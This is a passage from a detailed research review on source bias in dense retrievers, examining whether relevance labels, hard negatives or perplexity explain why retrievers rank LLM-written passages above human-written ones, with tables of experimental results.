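An example with two kinds of passage shows why this matters. Suppose that 80% of encyclopedia passages and 40% of shop listings are fluent, whether or not they carry a label. If 75% of positives and 25% of negatives come from encyclopedias, then 70% of positives and 50% of negatives are fluent, as before. But the best possible score now gives no bonus for fluency, because fluency doesn't help separate positives from negatives within either kind of passage. Fluent passages would still score higher on average, but making a shop listing more fluent would not raise its score.

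The theorem also describes an ideal scorer with unlimited data. A real network may use fluency as a rough substitute for a difference in subject, or may never learn a cue that would have helped. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa similarly did not use some of the cues for "contradiction" that BERT used.

The measured differences also imply a small bonus. If perplexity follows bell curves of equal width, the best possible score rises by 0.214 for each standard deviation that perplexity falls. The perplexity of LLM rewrites is 0.274 standard deviations lower, so their average bonus would be 0.214 × 0.274, or about 0.06. Word rarity would add less than 0.01. A bonus of 0.06 could decide the order of two versions of the same passage, because their scores are otherwise almost equal, but it would rarely change the order of passages with different content.

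Huang and colleagues treat perplexity and word rarity only as examples of how the groups differ. Other differences may matter more, or hard negatives may differ from positives more than the unlabelled collection does. Both measures also have tiny correlations with retrieval scores, and those for word rarity (0.003 to 0.012) are even weaker than those for perplexity.

### Why the choice of negatives matters

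According to the formula for the best possible score, the same labels can produce a large bonus, a small one or none, depending on the negatives. If all the negatives are other queries' positives, 70% of them are fluent too. The ratios are then 0.7/0.7 and 0.3/0.3, so both logarithms are 0 and the bonus disappears. The perplexity account does not predict this, so experiments that change only the negatives are a useful test of the two views.

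Many retrievers train on a mix, such as 127 in-batch negatives and one hard negative per query. The single hard negative can still matter, because nearly all in-batch negatives are off topic. Among passages about boiling eggs, the retriever mostly has to separate the positive from the hard negative. If 99% of the on-topic negatives are hard negatives, half of which are fluent, and the other 1% are other queries' positives, the best bonus among on-topic passages is still about 0.84.

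Missing labels could make this worse. Qu and colleagues found that most top-ranked unlabelled passages are relevant, so many hard negatives answer the query about as well as the positive does. Meaning then does little to distinguish them, and the loss rewards whatever else influenced the editor's choice, which might include style but also the order in which the editor read the passages.

In-batch negatives could also cause problems. *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search* (2022) hypothesizes that random in-batch negatives encourage a different shortcut in conversational search because they are so easy to tell apart from the positive. It examines hard negatives as a remedy.

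Under this theory, some kinds of training should not create a consistent preference. General-purpose embedding models train partly on symmetric tasks, such as matching sentences with the same meaning. Either sentence can serve as the query, so both sides of a pair have the same style on average. Contriever's first stage takes its positives and negatives from the same raw text, without any annotator choosing between them. In both cases, Huang and colleagues expect little difference in style between positives and negatives.

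### A shared direction in the vectors

If retrievers learn the style of labelled passages and apply it to LLM text, the two should be linked in their vectors. To check this, Huang and colleagues calculate two average differences:

$$\bar\delta_{\text{PN}}=\text{mean}\left[E_D(d^+)-E_D(d^-)\right],\qquad \bar\delta_{\text{LH}}=\text{mean}\left[E_D(d^{\text{LLM}})-E_D(d^{\text{human}})\right]$$

The researchers compute the positive-minus-negative average on MS MARCO, pairing each query's labelled passage with an unlabelled one picked at random from BM25's top ten. The difference within each pair partly reflects the query's topic. These topic-specific parts point in different directions and mostly cancel out over many queries, so the average reflects what labelled passages have in common. The researchers compute the LLM-minus-human average from rewrites and their originals, separately for each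 collection.

The researchers then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so 99.7% of random pairs fall between −0.108 and +0.108. In DRAGON's vectors, the similarity was above this range for most collections and near or below its upper limit for a few. The two averages were also aligned in other retrievers.

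Random directions are a weak baseline because a retriever's vectors don't spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If the differences between passages varied along only 50 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be about 0.14, and a cosine of 0.108 would be unremarkable. The researchers therefore ran a second check on DRAGON, in which they multiplied each human-to-LLM difference by +1 or −1 at random, then recalculated the average difference and its similarity to the positive-minus-negative direction. This removes only the consistent movement from human to LLM, and keeps each difference's length and the line it lies along. Averaged over the collections, none of the 1,000 random versions aligned as closely as the real differences did.

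The alignment is therefore very unlikely to be chance. But we can't tell from it which features the two differences share, and length or tidy formatting could contribute as much as fluency. The alignment also involves only document vectors, and moving a passage along this direction raises its score only if the query's vector has a positive component in that direction. The encoder may also have had some of this alignment before it was trained on any relevance labels.

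The shared direction is also only a small part of what a rewrite changes. On FEVER, a collection for checking claims against Wikipedia, the difference from each human passage to its LLM rewrite had an average cosine of 0.15 with the collection's overall direction. At that value, the direction accounts for about 2% of the difference's squared length. For one passage the cosine was −0.22, so the rewrite moved it the opposite way along that direction.

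### Planting an artifact

Researchers can't change how annotators chose passages in a real collection, but they can add an artificial difference between relevant and unlabelled documents. Valentini and colleagues did this with LoTTE, a collection of questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They took 1,000 queries, each with one relevant document, and about 200,000 unlabelled documents with similar topics and lengths. They then put the string "[X]" at the start of a fraction $M$ of the relevant documents and a fraction $1-M$ of the unlabelled ones.

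The researchers fine-tuned two small pre-trained models, E5-small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with BM25 hard negatives and in-batch negatives. They tested the retrievers on another 1,000 queries. Exactly half of the relevant documents for these queries carried the marker, so it was useless in the test. The table shows the three training conditions and the bonus that the density ratio implies when the negatives come from the unlabelled documents.

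| $M$ | Relevant documents with the marker | Unlabelled documents with the marker | Implied bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | no upper limit |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | ln 81, or about 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

After training at 50%, relevant documents were equally easy to find with or without the marker. At 90%, relevant documents without it ranked lower for the queries they answered, and at 100% the gap was wider. BM25 showed no significant gap. Before fine-tuning, E5-small's vectors did not separate relevant from unlabelled documents, even with the marker in place. After training at 90%, the two groups occupied different regions of the vector space.

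This is direct evidence that relevance labels can teach a retriever to reward a feature unrelated to the query. Pre-training can't explain the result, because each model started from the same point in all three conditions. But a fixed string at the start of a document is much easier to detect than fluency. The implied bonus of 4.4 is also about 75 times the 0.06 calculated from perplexity on MS MARCO, so the experiment doesn't establish that retrievers pick up such weak differences.

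### Estimating the prior of a real retriever

To look for a relevance prior in retrievers that people use, Valentini and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the document vectors of bge-en-icl, a retriever built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral. (It is a different model from the BGE that Huang and colleagues tested.) The classifier is a logistic regression:

$$\hat P(R=1\mid d)=\sigma\left(\mathbf w\cdot E_D(d)+b\right)$$

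The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training fits $\mathbf w$ and $b$ to the data and leaves the retriever unchanged. The positives and negatives come from the retriever's training set, which includes MS MARCO, FEVER and Natural Questions as well as tasks other than search. The classifier never receives a query, so it can succeed only if the positives differ from the negatives in a way that doesn't depend on the query.

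The researchers tested it on documents that were not in its training data, comparing documents labelled relevant with unlabelled ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a random relevant document gets a higher prior than a random unlabelled one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Collection | AUC (95% interval) | Same dataset in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.926–0.940 | yes |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.886–0.911 | no |
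| MIRACL | 0.834–0.845 | no |
| Natural Questions | 0.753–0.772 | yes |
| DBpedia | 0.636–0.655 | no |
| MS MARCO | 0.590–0.648 | yes |
| FiQA | 0.536–0.603 | yes |
| LoTTE | 0.546–0.550 | no |
| SciFact | 0.450–0.545 | no |
| NFCorpus | 0.426–0.500 | no |

The MIRACL result is especially informative because the classifier had no training examples from that dataset, a set of questions over Wikipedia paragraphs. The prior is much weaker on MS MARCO, the main dataset in the debate about source bias. The classifier's AUC there is about 0.62, only slightly above the 56% that Huang and colleagues' perplexity figures imply, even though the classifier can use everything the vector encodes.

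Valentini and colleagues also compared three retrievers: bge-en-icl, NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. They trained a separate classifier on each retriever's vectors and used it to score 10,000 random documents from each of two collections, LoTTE and MIRACL. Scores from different retrievers correlated at 0.49 to 0.54 on LoTTE and 0.55 to 0.69 on MIRACL.

The researchers attribute this agreement to overlap in the retrievers' training data. Some agreement would be likely even without that overlap, because all three classifiers learned from labels in the same training set. If longer documents are more often labeled relevant, a classifier can learn this from any vectors that encode length, even if the retriever doesn't use length to score documents.

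### What labelled passages look like

To find out what the classifier detects, the researchers gave an LLM 500 pairs, each of one relevant and one unlabelled document, and asked it to describe how the two groups differ. The groups had neutral names that didn't reveal which was which. A second LLM then used only the description to sort 250 new documents, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Collection | Accuracy | Documents labelled relevant | Unlabelled documents | Likely reason |
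|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 80.8% | Full summaries of well-known subjects | Very short entries on obscure subjects | The claims came from heavily visited Wikipedia articles |
| MIRACL | 67.2% | Opening paragraphs that name and define their subject | Paragraphs from later in an article, often starting with "he" or "it" | The questions came from the first 100 words of articles |
| Natural Questions | 64.0% | Coherent introductions | Fragments, captions and list items | Many Google searches ask who or what something is |

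Valentini and colleagues proposed each likely reason by connecting the descriptions to how each dataset was built. They did not test how much the descriptions depend on the choice of LLM or prompt.

These differences are much broader than fluency. A paragraph that begins "He died at San Diego" is fluent, but a reader who sees it alone can't tell who died. On FEVER, the main differences are length and fame. On Climate-FEVER, where the descriptions gave 89.6% accuracy, much of the difference is subject matter, because the relevant documents are about the climate and the unlabelled ones cover all of Wikipedia.

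The researchers then used the same method to compare documents with high and low priors, and here the differences are closer to style. High-prior MS MARCO passages are clean and educational, while low-prior ones are often commercial or badly formatted, with garbled apostrophes and missing letters. Sorting new passages by this description was 69.2% accurate. Garbled characters are very hard for a language model to predict, and an LLM that rewrites a passage will usually remove them. Damaged text could therefore explain some of the perplexity gap that Huang and colleagues found on MS MARCO, both between labelled and unlabelled passages and between LLM and human text.

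On LoTTE, high-prior answers explain theory and low-prior answers give practical instructions, a distinction that holds with 73.6% accuracy. LoTTE's own labels barely favour high-prior answers (AUC 0.55). The classifier seems to have learned this preference from other datasets and applied it to LoTTE, where it is of little use.

The prior also captures more than perplexity. Even among passages matched on perplexity and nine other features, the three retrievers retrieved high-prior passages more easily.

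### How much could come from pre-training

A classifier can find a pattern in a retriever's vectors even if training on relevance labels didn't create it. A language model may already represent complete, well-formed paragraphs differently from fragments because that helps it predict text. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran the same test on Mistral-7B-v0.3, the pre-trained model behind bge-en-icl, training both classifiers on the same million documents.

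The fine-tuned model had a higher AUC on eight of ten collections, and on five of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The gap was largest on Climate-FEVER, FEVER, MIRACL and Natural Questions, where the prior is strongest. Mistral did better only on NFCorpus and SciFact, where both models were close to chance. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the separation but some of it already exists after pre-training.

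Even the increase may not come entirely from relevance labels. The fine-tuning data also included classification, clustering and sentence-matching tasks, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the labels. The researchers also used the vector of each document's last token, and before fine-tuning, Mistral had not been trained to summarise a document in that vector. Fine-tuning could therefore make many properties of a document easier to read from it, including some that the retriever doesn't reward.

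## Does the preference appear only after training on relevance labels?

Predictable text may score higher because language modelling and retrieval training change a network in related ways. A retriever should then favour LLM text as soon as it can retrieve, and Wang and colleagues therefore describe source bias as inherent in retrievers built on pre-trained language models. Alternatively, the relevance labels may teach the preference. In that case, a retriever trained without labels should have no consistent preference, and training on labels should make it favour LLM text.

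A stronger preference after label training would not decide between these accounts, because label training usually makes a retriever more accurate, and Wang and colleagues also argue that more accurate retrievers have more source bias. A better test is to measure the preference in a retriever that works but has never been trained on labels. Wang and colleagues tested only fully trained retrievers, and even their Contriever was the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Two papers from 2026 compare retrievers at earlier stages of training.

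### Thirteen retrievers with three kinds of training

Huang, Bi and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on the 14 datasets of the Cocktail benchmark. Five were trained mainly on relevance labels, including RetroMAE, a bi-encoder with an extra pre-training stage. Another five were general-purpose embedding models trained on a mix of tasks. The last three, trained without relevance labels, were Contriever and E5, each after its first training stage, and SimCSE. SimCSE learns from raw sentences by running each one through the network twice, with different parts randomly switched off, and matching the two resulting vectors.

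| Retriever | Training | Datasets favouring LLM text | Average ΔNDSR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | relevance labels | 14 of 14 | −0.106 |
| TAS-B | relevance labels | 14 of 14 | −0.115 |
| coCondenser | relevance labels | 14 of 14 | −0.104 |
| RetroMAE | relevance labels | 14 of 14 | −0.099 |
| DRAGON | relevance labels | 14 of 14 | −0.099 |
| GTE | general-purpose | 13 of 14 | −0.072 |
| BGE | general-purpose | 7 of 14 | −0.013 |
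| E5 | general-purpose | 4 of 14 | +0.007 |
| M3E | general-purpose | 3 of 14 | +0.061 |
| BCE | general-purpose | 2 of 14 | +0.204 |
| E5, first stage only | no labels | 8 of 14 | −0.020 |
| Contriever, first stage only | no labels | 7 of 14 | +0.019 |
| SimCSE | no labels | 1 of 14 | +0.167 |

All 70 results for the label-trained retrievers favour LLM text, and 61 of them are statistically significant. An average of −0.10 means that LLM passages hold about 55% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. The results aren't independent, since three of the datasets share the MS MARCO collection and the five retrievers have overlapping training data. Even so, the results for the other two groups are much less consistent.

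However, a retriever can strongly favour LLM text without training on relevance labels, though it may favour human text on another dataset. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the first stage of E5 scored −0.348, the strongest preference for LLM text among all 182 results. On DL19, SimCSE scored +0.428 in favour of human text.

The groups also overlap. According to Xion and Nejdl, the second stage of E5's training includes MS MARCO, yet the finished model has almost no preference on average. Label training may have less effect when mixed with other tasks. GTE, also a general-purpose model, behaves much like the label-trained group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models may train partly on retrieval data, and describe the groups as common ways of training, not a strict division. Because the groups differ in much else besides labels, adding labels to a single model is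 a more informative test.

### The same models before and after MS MARCO

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models that had been trained without relevance labels on MS MARCO, using the same contrastive loss and settings for each. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets. The size of a preference is the absolute value of ΔNDSR@5, so preferences for human and LLM text don't cancel out.

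| Model | Datasets favouring LLM text | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average size of preference | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 7 → 12 | +0.019 → −0.066 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.450 → 0.516 |
| E5 | 8 → 13 | −0.020 → −0.107 | 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.532 → 0.580 |
| SimCSE | 1 → 13 | +0.167 → −0.089 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.257 → 0.491 |

Before fine-tuning, 16 of the 42 results favoured LLM text, and afterwards 38 did. Contriever's result on MS MARCO itself fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so its strong preference for human text nearly disappeared but did not reverse.

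Fine-tuning moved 34 of the 42 results towards LLM text. These include all 26 that had favoured human text, 22 of which switched to favouring LLM text. In the other eight of the 42, the model already favoured LLM text and fine-tuning weakened the preference. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever went from −0.273 to −0.004.

The results ranged from −0.348 to +0.428 before fine-tuning and from −0.282 to +0.121 afterwards. The average preference became smaller in all three models, but nearly all the preferences were now in the same direction. Fine-tuning therefore didn't just add a fixed bonus for LLM text to the existing preferences. The changes are what one would expect if training on the same labels partly replaced the three models' different tendencies with shared ones.

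Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with two more random seeds. The average size of the preference hardly changed, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.008 across the three runs of each model. Those averages don't include the preference's direction, so they don't show whether every run favoured LLM text on the same datasets.

Length doesn't explain the shift either. When the LLM versions were longer than the human passages, 64 of the 70 results for the label-trained retrievers still favoured LLM text. Fine-tuning the three other models raised the number of their results that favoured LLM text from 13 to 34 of 42. The original rewrites for DBpedia were also slightly longer than the human passages, and all five label-trained retrievers favoured them.

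### A second study with less consistent shifts

Xion and Nejdl followed four retrievers through training on SciFact and NQ320K, using Dai and colleagues' pairs of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites. The four were Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever, which learns from automatically generated queries instead of human labels. They trained E5 and both AugTrievers for one pass through MS MARCO. For Contriever, they used a public version already trained on MS MARCO.

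The table gives Relative Δ at rank 1 before and after MS MARCO training. It also gives the share of queries for which a relevant passage from either source ranked first, which is the sum of the two NDCG@1 scores.

| Model | SciFact: Relative Δ | SciFact: relevant passage first | NQ320K: Relative Δ | NQ320K: relevant passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 → −25.5 | 50% → 55% | +17.7 → −22.6 | 43% → 58% |
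| E5, first stage | −117.2 → −37.7 | 26% → 23% | +51.0 → −17.2 | 53% → 25% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3 → −75.9 | 46% → 10% | −95.6 → +7.4 | 30% → 19% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4 → −71.4 | 47% → 9% | −91.3 → −5.3 | 39% → 18% |

Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards LLM text. Seven of the eight results favour LLM text after training, but only five moved in that direction. On NQ320K, both AugTrievers began with a very strong preference for LLM text and lost almost all of it, ending at +7.4 and −5.3. About 1,400 queries determine each of these final values, so the standard error is roughly 5 points and neither value is clearly different from zero.

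A bigger concern is that all three models that Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned themselves became worse at retrieval on both datasets, in some cases drastically. After training, Hybrid-All ranked a relevant passage first for only about 28 of the 300 SciFact queries. That passage was the LLM version for 19 of them and the human version for 9, so the Relative Δ of −71.4 is based on very few queries. Fine-tuning that makes retrieval this much worse may also change a model's preferences in ways that have little to do with the labels.

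Contriever is the exception. Its accuracy improved and its preference reversed on both datasets. E5 offers another comparison, since its finished version also works well. Its Relative Δ was −117.2 on SciFact and +51.0 on NQ320K after the first stage of training, and −22.7 and −29.4 in the finished version. All four comparisons for these two retrievers end with a preference for LLM text, and three moved towards it. This agrees with the larger experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which training on labels made mixed preferences consistent but did not always strengthen an existing preference for LLM text.

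The two papers don't fully agree about the finished E5. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it was neutral on SciFact (+0.004) and favoured human text on their version of Natural Questions (+0.153). The papers use different measures, and their Natural Questions collections contain different passages. When a retriever's preference is weak, these differences could change which kind of text it appears to favour.

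### Training passages written by people or by an LLM

Xion and Nejdl also fine-tuned the four models on the datasets they were tested on, with no MS MARCO data. They used the original human passages in one version of the experiment and the Llama 2 rewrites in the other. The queries, labels and settings stayed the same, which isolates the effect of who wrote the training text.

| Model | SciFact, human-written training text | SciFact, LLM-written training text | NQ320K, human-written training text | NQ320K, LLM-written training text |
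|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, first stage | −10.0 | −16.7 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever | −16.5 | −57.1 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | +17.1 | −24.5 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | −10.2 | −54.8 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

The values are again Relative Δ at rank 1. Replacing human-written training text with LLM rewrites shifted all eight results towards favouring LLM text. Four of the five results that had favoured human text now favoured LLM text. For Contriever on NQ320K, the LLM version's share of correct first results rose from 26% to 62%.

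Training on human-written NQ320K made all four models favour human text, including both AugTrievers, which had strongly favoured LLM text before. So training on relevance labels doesn't always produce a preference for LLM text. Training on human-written SciFact had mixed effects, perhaps partly because it has only 1,408 training pairs.

The simplest form of the label account doesn't predict these results, because the positives and negatives come from the same source in each version of the experiment. Xion and Nejdl describe a standard InfoNCE loss and mention no mined hard negatives. If the negatives were other queries' positives, training should not have given either source a scoring advantage.

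Xion and Nejdl attribute this to the models overfitting to the style of their training text. A retriever trained to match queries to human-written Wikipedia passages may do this less well when the wording is different. Memorization of particular passages could also contribute, because the training and test queries share a collection. A retriever may have been trained on the human version of a passage that the test then pairs with an unfamiliar rewrite. Either way, familiarity with the training text appears to be a source of preference separate from any difference between positives and negatives.

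Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which retrievers train on the LLM text spreading across the web, rank more of it highly, and make human-written text harder to find.

### When an LLM supplies the labels

Developers now also use LLMs to decide which passages are relevant, and these labels could affect retrievers differently from LLM-written passages. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that LLMs call passages relevant more often than human judges do, and that query words alone can sway them even when the passage is off topic. The same leniency appears in more recent models in *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, where every LLM annotator marked fewer documents irrelevant than any human annotator did. Asking the LLMs for a reason before the score gave no clear improvement.

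An LLM judge can approve too many passages without preferring LLM style. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a direct test for this preference, in which an LLM judged original MS MARCO passages and LLM rewrites of them. The judge came from the same model family as the LLM that wrote the rewrites, but it did not rate them as more relevant and gave them slightly more low scores. The test covered only one pair of models, but it suggests that labels from an LLM need not favour LLM text.

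LLM labels could reduce source bias. They would mark as relevant many of the good answers that MS MARCO's editors left unlabelled, so fewer good answers would be used as negatives. And if an LLM rates passages higher for containing query words, a retriever trained on its labels may learn to do the same, which would favour human-written text when people write the queries. But the extra labels could create new differences in style between positives and negatives.

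The available training experiments don't show whether the preference appears only after training on relevance labels, because they measured only relevance. *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (2025) reports that rankers trained with additional labels from LLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters outperformed rankers trained without those labels. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes a similar gain for Apple's App Store after developers added millions of LLM-made labels to the training data. A ranker could improve on relevance while its preference for one source grew, shrank or stayed the same.

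Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xion and Nejdl tested embedding models with billions of parameters, so their before-and-after results may not hold for the LLM-based retrievers of 2025 and 2026.

### Changing only the negatives

The label account also predicts that the preference will largely disappear when the negatives are labelled passages too. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on the same MS MARCO labels with different negatives.

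| Negatives | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Datasets favouring LLM text | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other queries' positives in the batch | −0.023 | 7 of 14 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one mined hard negative | −0.097 | 13 of 14 | 0.493 |
| One mined hard negative only | −0.109 | 14 of 14 | 0.487 |

With in-batch negatives alone, the retriever favoured LLM text on half of the datasets and human text on the other half. More than half of the average preference came from TREC-COVID, where the retriever scored −0.182. Adding one hard negative per query, taken from the whole collection, made the average preference about four times as strong and shifted the preference towards LLM text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

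This comparison is the strongest evidence for the label account, because all three retrievers start from BERT and learn from the same positive passages. It also shows that relevance labels alone aren't enough to produce a consistent preference. Whether the preference is consistent depends on which passages the retriever learns to rank below the positive ones.

The three conditions came out in the same order with two more random seeds. The average size of the preference was 0.041 to 0.053 after in-batch training and 0.085 to 0.100 in the two conditions with hard negatives. (Two of the averages for the first seed don't match the results for individual datasets, but they are off by only about 0.01.) The two conditions with hard negatives differed by at most 0.006 in any run, so there is only weak evidence that removing the in-batch negatives makes the preference even stronger.

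But hard negatives also differ from in-batch negatives in difficulty, topic and how many are relevant but unlabelled. Huang and colleagues therefore tried to keep the negatives hard while changing where they came from. For each query, they ran BM25 only over passages labelled relevant to other training queries and used the top result as the negative. The average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.023, the same as with in-batch negatives, and the retriever favoured LLM text on eight of the 14 datasets.

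Huang and colleagues conclude that mining hard negatives doesn't cause a strong preference by itself and that the composition of the pool is decisive. But the control may not have kept the negatives equally hard. A search restricted to labelled passages has fewer close matches to find, and probably returns fewer passages that answer the query but aren't marked relevant. Consistent with this, hard negatives from the whole collection raised average NDCG@5 from 0.475 to 0.493, while those from the labelled passages raised it only to 0.478. A stricter control would match the two kinds of negatives on BM25 score and on how often they answer the query. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate style from difficulty, topic and missing labels, and they call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

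They also checked whether the preference is specific to MS MARCO, using the released retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions alone. It favoured LLM text on all 14 datasets, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263, a preference more than twice as strong as the typical MS MARCO retriever's. On FiQA, the score was −0.631, which gives LLM text about 82% of the weighted top five places. Training on Natural Questions may produce a stronger preference because its labelled passages differ more from the rest than MS MARCO's do, as Valentini and colleagues found when they estimated the relevance prior on both datasets.

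This appears to contradict Xion and Nejdl's result that training on human-written NQ320K makes retrievers favour human text. The negatives could explain the difference. Karpukhin and colleagues' best training method added a hard negative from the rest of Wikipedia to each query, whereas Xion and Nejdl mention no such negatives. The starting models, training passages and measures also differ, so testing this explanation would require an experiment on Natural Questions that changes only the negatives.

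### Replies open to the perplexity account

Better retrieval does not seem to fully explain the shift towards LLM text after label training, though a defender of the perplexity account could argue that it does. Wang and colleagues expect source bias to grow with accuracy, and all three models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned became more accurate on average. But accuracy fell in six of the 42 comparisons, and in five of those six the results still moved towards LLM text. On FiQA, for instance, E5's NDCG@5 fell from 0.373 to 0.336 while its ΔNDSR@5 went from −0.052 to −0.212. The first stage of E5 was also more accurate on average than the fine-tuned SimCSE (0.532 against 0.491), yet had a much weaker overall preference for LLM text.

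Another possible reply is that retrievers trained without relevance labels do favour predictable text, but another tendency hides this. In its first training stage, Contriever learns to match pieces cut from the same text. These pieces often share words, so Contriever may learn to reward exact word matches. With human-written queries, exact matching would help the human-written version of a passage, as it does with BM25. Training on labels could then weaken the reliance on exact matches and reveal the existing preference for predictable text.

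This could explain why Contriever at first favoured human text on MS MARCO, but people also wrote the questions in HotpotQA, where it strongly favoured LLM text. The reply also does not easily explain why the BERT retriever trained on in-batch negatives had no consistent preference, since that retriever never went through Contriever's first stage. Defenders of the reply would need to find another tendency that hides the effect of perplexity in that retriever but stops hiding it when hard negatives are added.

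The perplexity account is easier to defend without the claim that the preference is inherent. Wang and colleagues hold that retrievers learned to use perplexity from human-written text, and MS MARCO's labelled passages do have lower perplexity than the rest. A network could learn to recognise predictable text during pre-training, then learn to score it higher from the contrast between labelled and unlabelled passages. Low perplexity would still raise a passage's score, but explaining why would no longer require the argument from shared gradients.

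None of the before-and-after experiments can rule this out, because they measure which source a retriever favours, not which feature of the text it responds to. Xion and Nejdl give more direct evidence about the feature by comparing perplexity and relevance scores within pairs of passages. The two scores agreed only about half the time.

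## Does perplexity predict which document is ranked higher?

Retrievers that favour LLM text may be responding to its low perplexity or to another feature, such as tidy formatting or self-contained sentences. If low perplexity itself raises the score, as Wang and colleagues claim, passages with lower perplexity should score higher.

LLM text still tends to have low perplexity, though the size of the effect varies by model. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three recent LLMs rewrote personal narratives that had an average perplexity of 22.8 under the small language model GPT-2. The average fell to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites and 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's, but only to 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If perplexity drives source bias, retrievers should favour GPT-5.4's versions most and Gemini's least.

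Results for older LLMs don't show such a clear order. Wang and colleagues measured source bias on SciFact with rewrites by Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral. A passage has the same BERT perplexity whichever retriever scores it, so if perplexity explained the bias, all six retrievers should have favoured the same LLM most. Three favoured Llama 2's text most, and three favoured GPT-3.5's. With only 300 queries, some of this disagreement could be due to chance.

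If retrievers favored low perplexity itself, they should also rank bad but predictable text higher. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text full of repetitions has one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that uses "carrot" to describe a sound has the highest.

### Counting agreement within pairs

For each test query, Xion and Nejdl take the relevant human-written passage and its Llama 2 rewrite, and compute the retriever's score for each. They then reattach BERT's original language-modelling head to the retriever's encoder and use it to measure the perplexity of both passages. They count a pair as an agreement if the passage with lower perplexity also has the higher score.

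E5 and Contriever had agreement rates close to 50% or below at every stage of training tested. On SciFact, Contriever's rate was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards.

The 46.1% rate after MS MARCO training is more informative than the rate before it. Before training, Contriever favours human text on SciFact, so there is no preference for LLM text to explain, and a rate below 50% is expected if the rewrites have lower perplexity. After training, Contriever favours LLM text, ranking the rewrite first in about 56% of the cases where a relevant passage tops the list. If low perplexity caused this preference, the passage with lower perplexity should usually score higher, but it does so in fewer than half of the pairs.

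For a retriever that favours LLM text, scores and perplexity can agree in more than 50% of pairs by chance. Suppose the rewrite scores higher in 56% of pairs and has lower perplexity in 80%, and the two are unrelated. The higher-scoring document would still have the lower perplexity in 0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.20, or about 54%, of pairs. A rate slightly above 50% would therefore have been weak evidence for the perplexity explanation, and 46.1% is no evidence for it.

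The test could miss a small effect. With about 300 pairs, the standard error is roughly 3 points, so 46.1% is not reliably different from 50%. The count also weights trivial and large differences in perplexity equally. NQ320K has 7,830 test queries, which reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points, and agreement was also close to 50% or lower there. These results make a large effect unlikely in these retrievers.

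### Can the old head measure perplexity on a new encoder?

A defender of the perplexity account could object that BERT's head was trained on the original encoder's vectors. Retrieval training changes those vectors but not the head, so applying the head to the new vectors may no longer give a sound measure of perplexity.

Some evidence supports this objection. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) put the original heads back on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa encoders. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose during fine-tuning, and after the first pass through the training data it had risen much more for RoBERTa than for BERT. *BERTnesia* (2021) warns that models may lose some of their ability to predict hidden words after fine-tuning on another task, such as ranking.

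However, the old head can still produce relevant words. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) passed the query and passage vectors of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever through BERT's original head without further training. For a question about where the Great Lakes meet the ocean, the most probable words included "lakes", "shore" and "river".

But retrieval training had changed which words the head ranked highest. Ram and colleagues looked at the words that a question shares with its relevant passage. The share of these words among the 20 most probable for the passage's vector rose from 8% before training to 53% after. If the vectors of single tokens change similarly, the head may give likely query words such as "lakes" a higher probability than before, and words such as "the" a lower one. The measured perplexity would then partly reflect how likely a passage's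 words are to appear in a query.

A poor fit matters for the agreement test only if it changes which passage in a pair has the lower perplexity. If it triples all perplexities, a human passage at 20 and a rewrite at 15 become 60 and 45, and the rewrite still has the lower value. If it raises the rewrite's perplexity by a larger factor, perhaps because the rewrite contains rarer words, the order could reverse.

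Wang and colleagues can't easily raise this objection, because their own test of Corollary 2 uses the same device. A poor fit is a bigger problem in that test, which compares different encoders, because the head may fit some better than others. Xion and Nejdl compare two passages under the same encoder, so any error that affects both equally cancels out.

### Correlations across millions of pairs

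Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in their correlations across 57.6 million query-document pairs by measuring perplexity with a separate language model. Some queries produce higher scores than others for every document, so they first standardized the scores within each query by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

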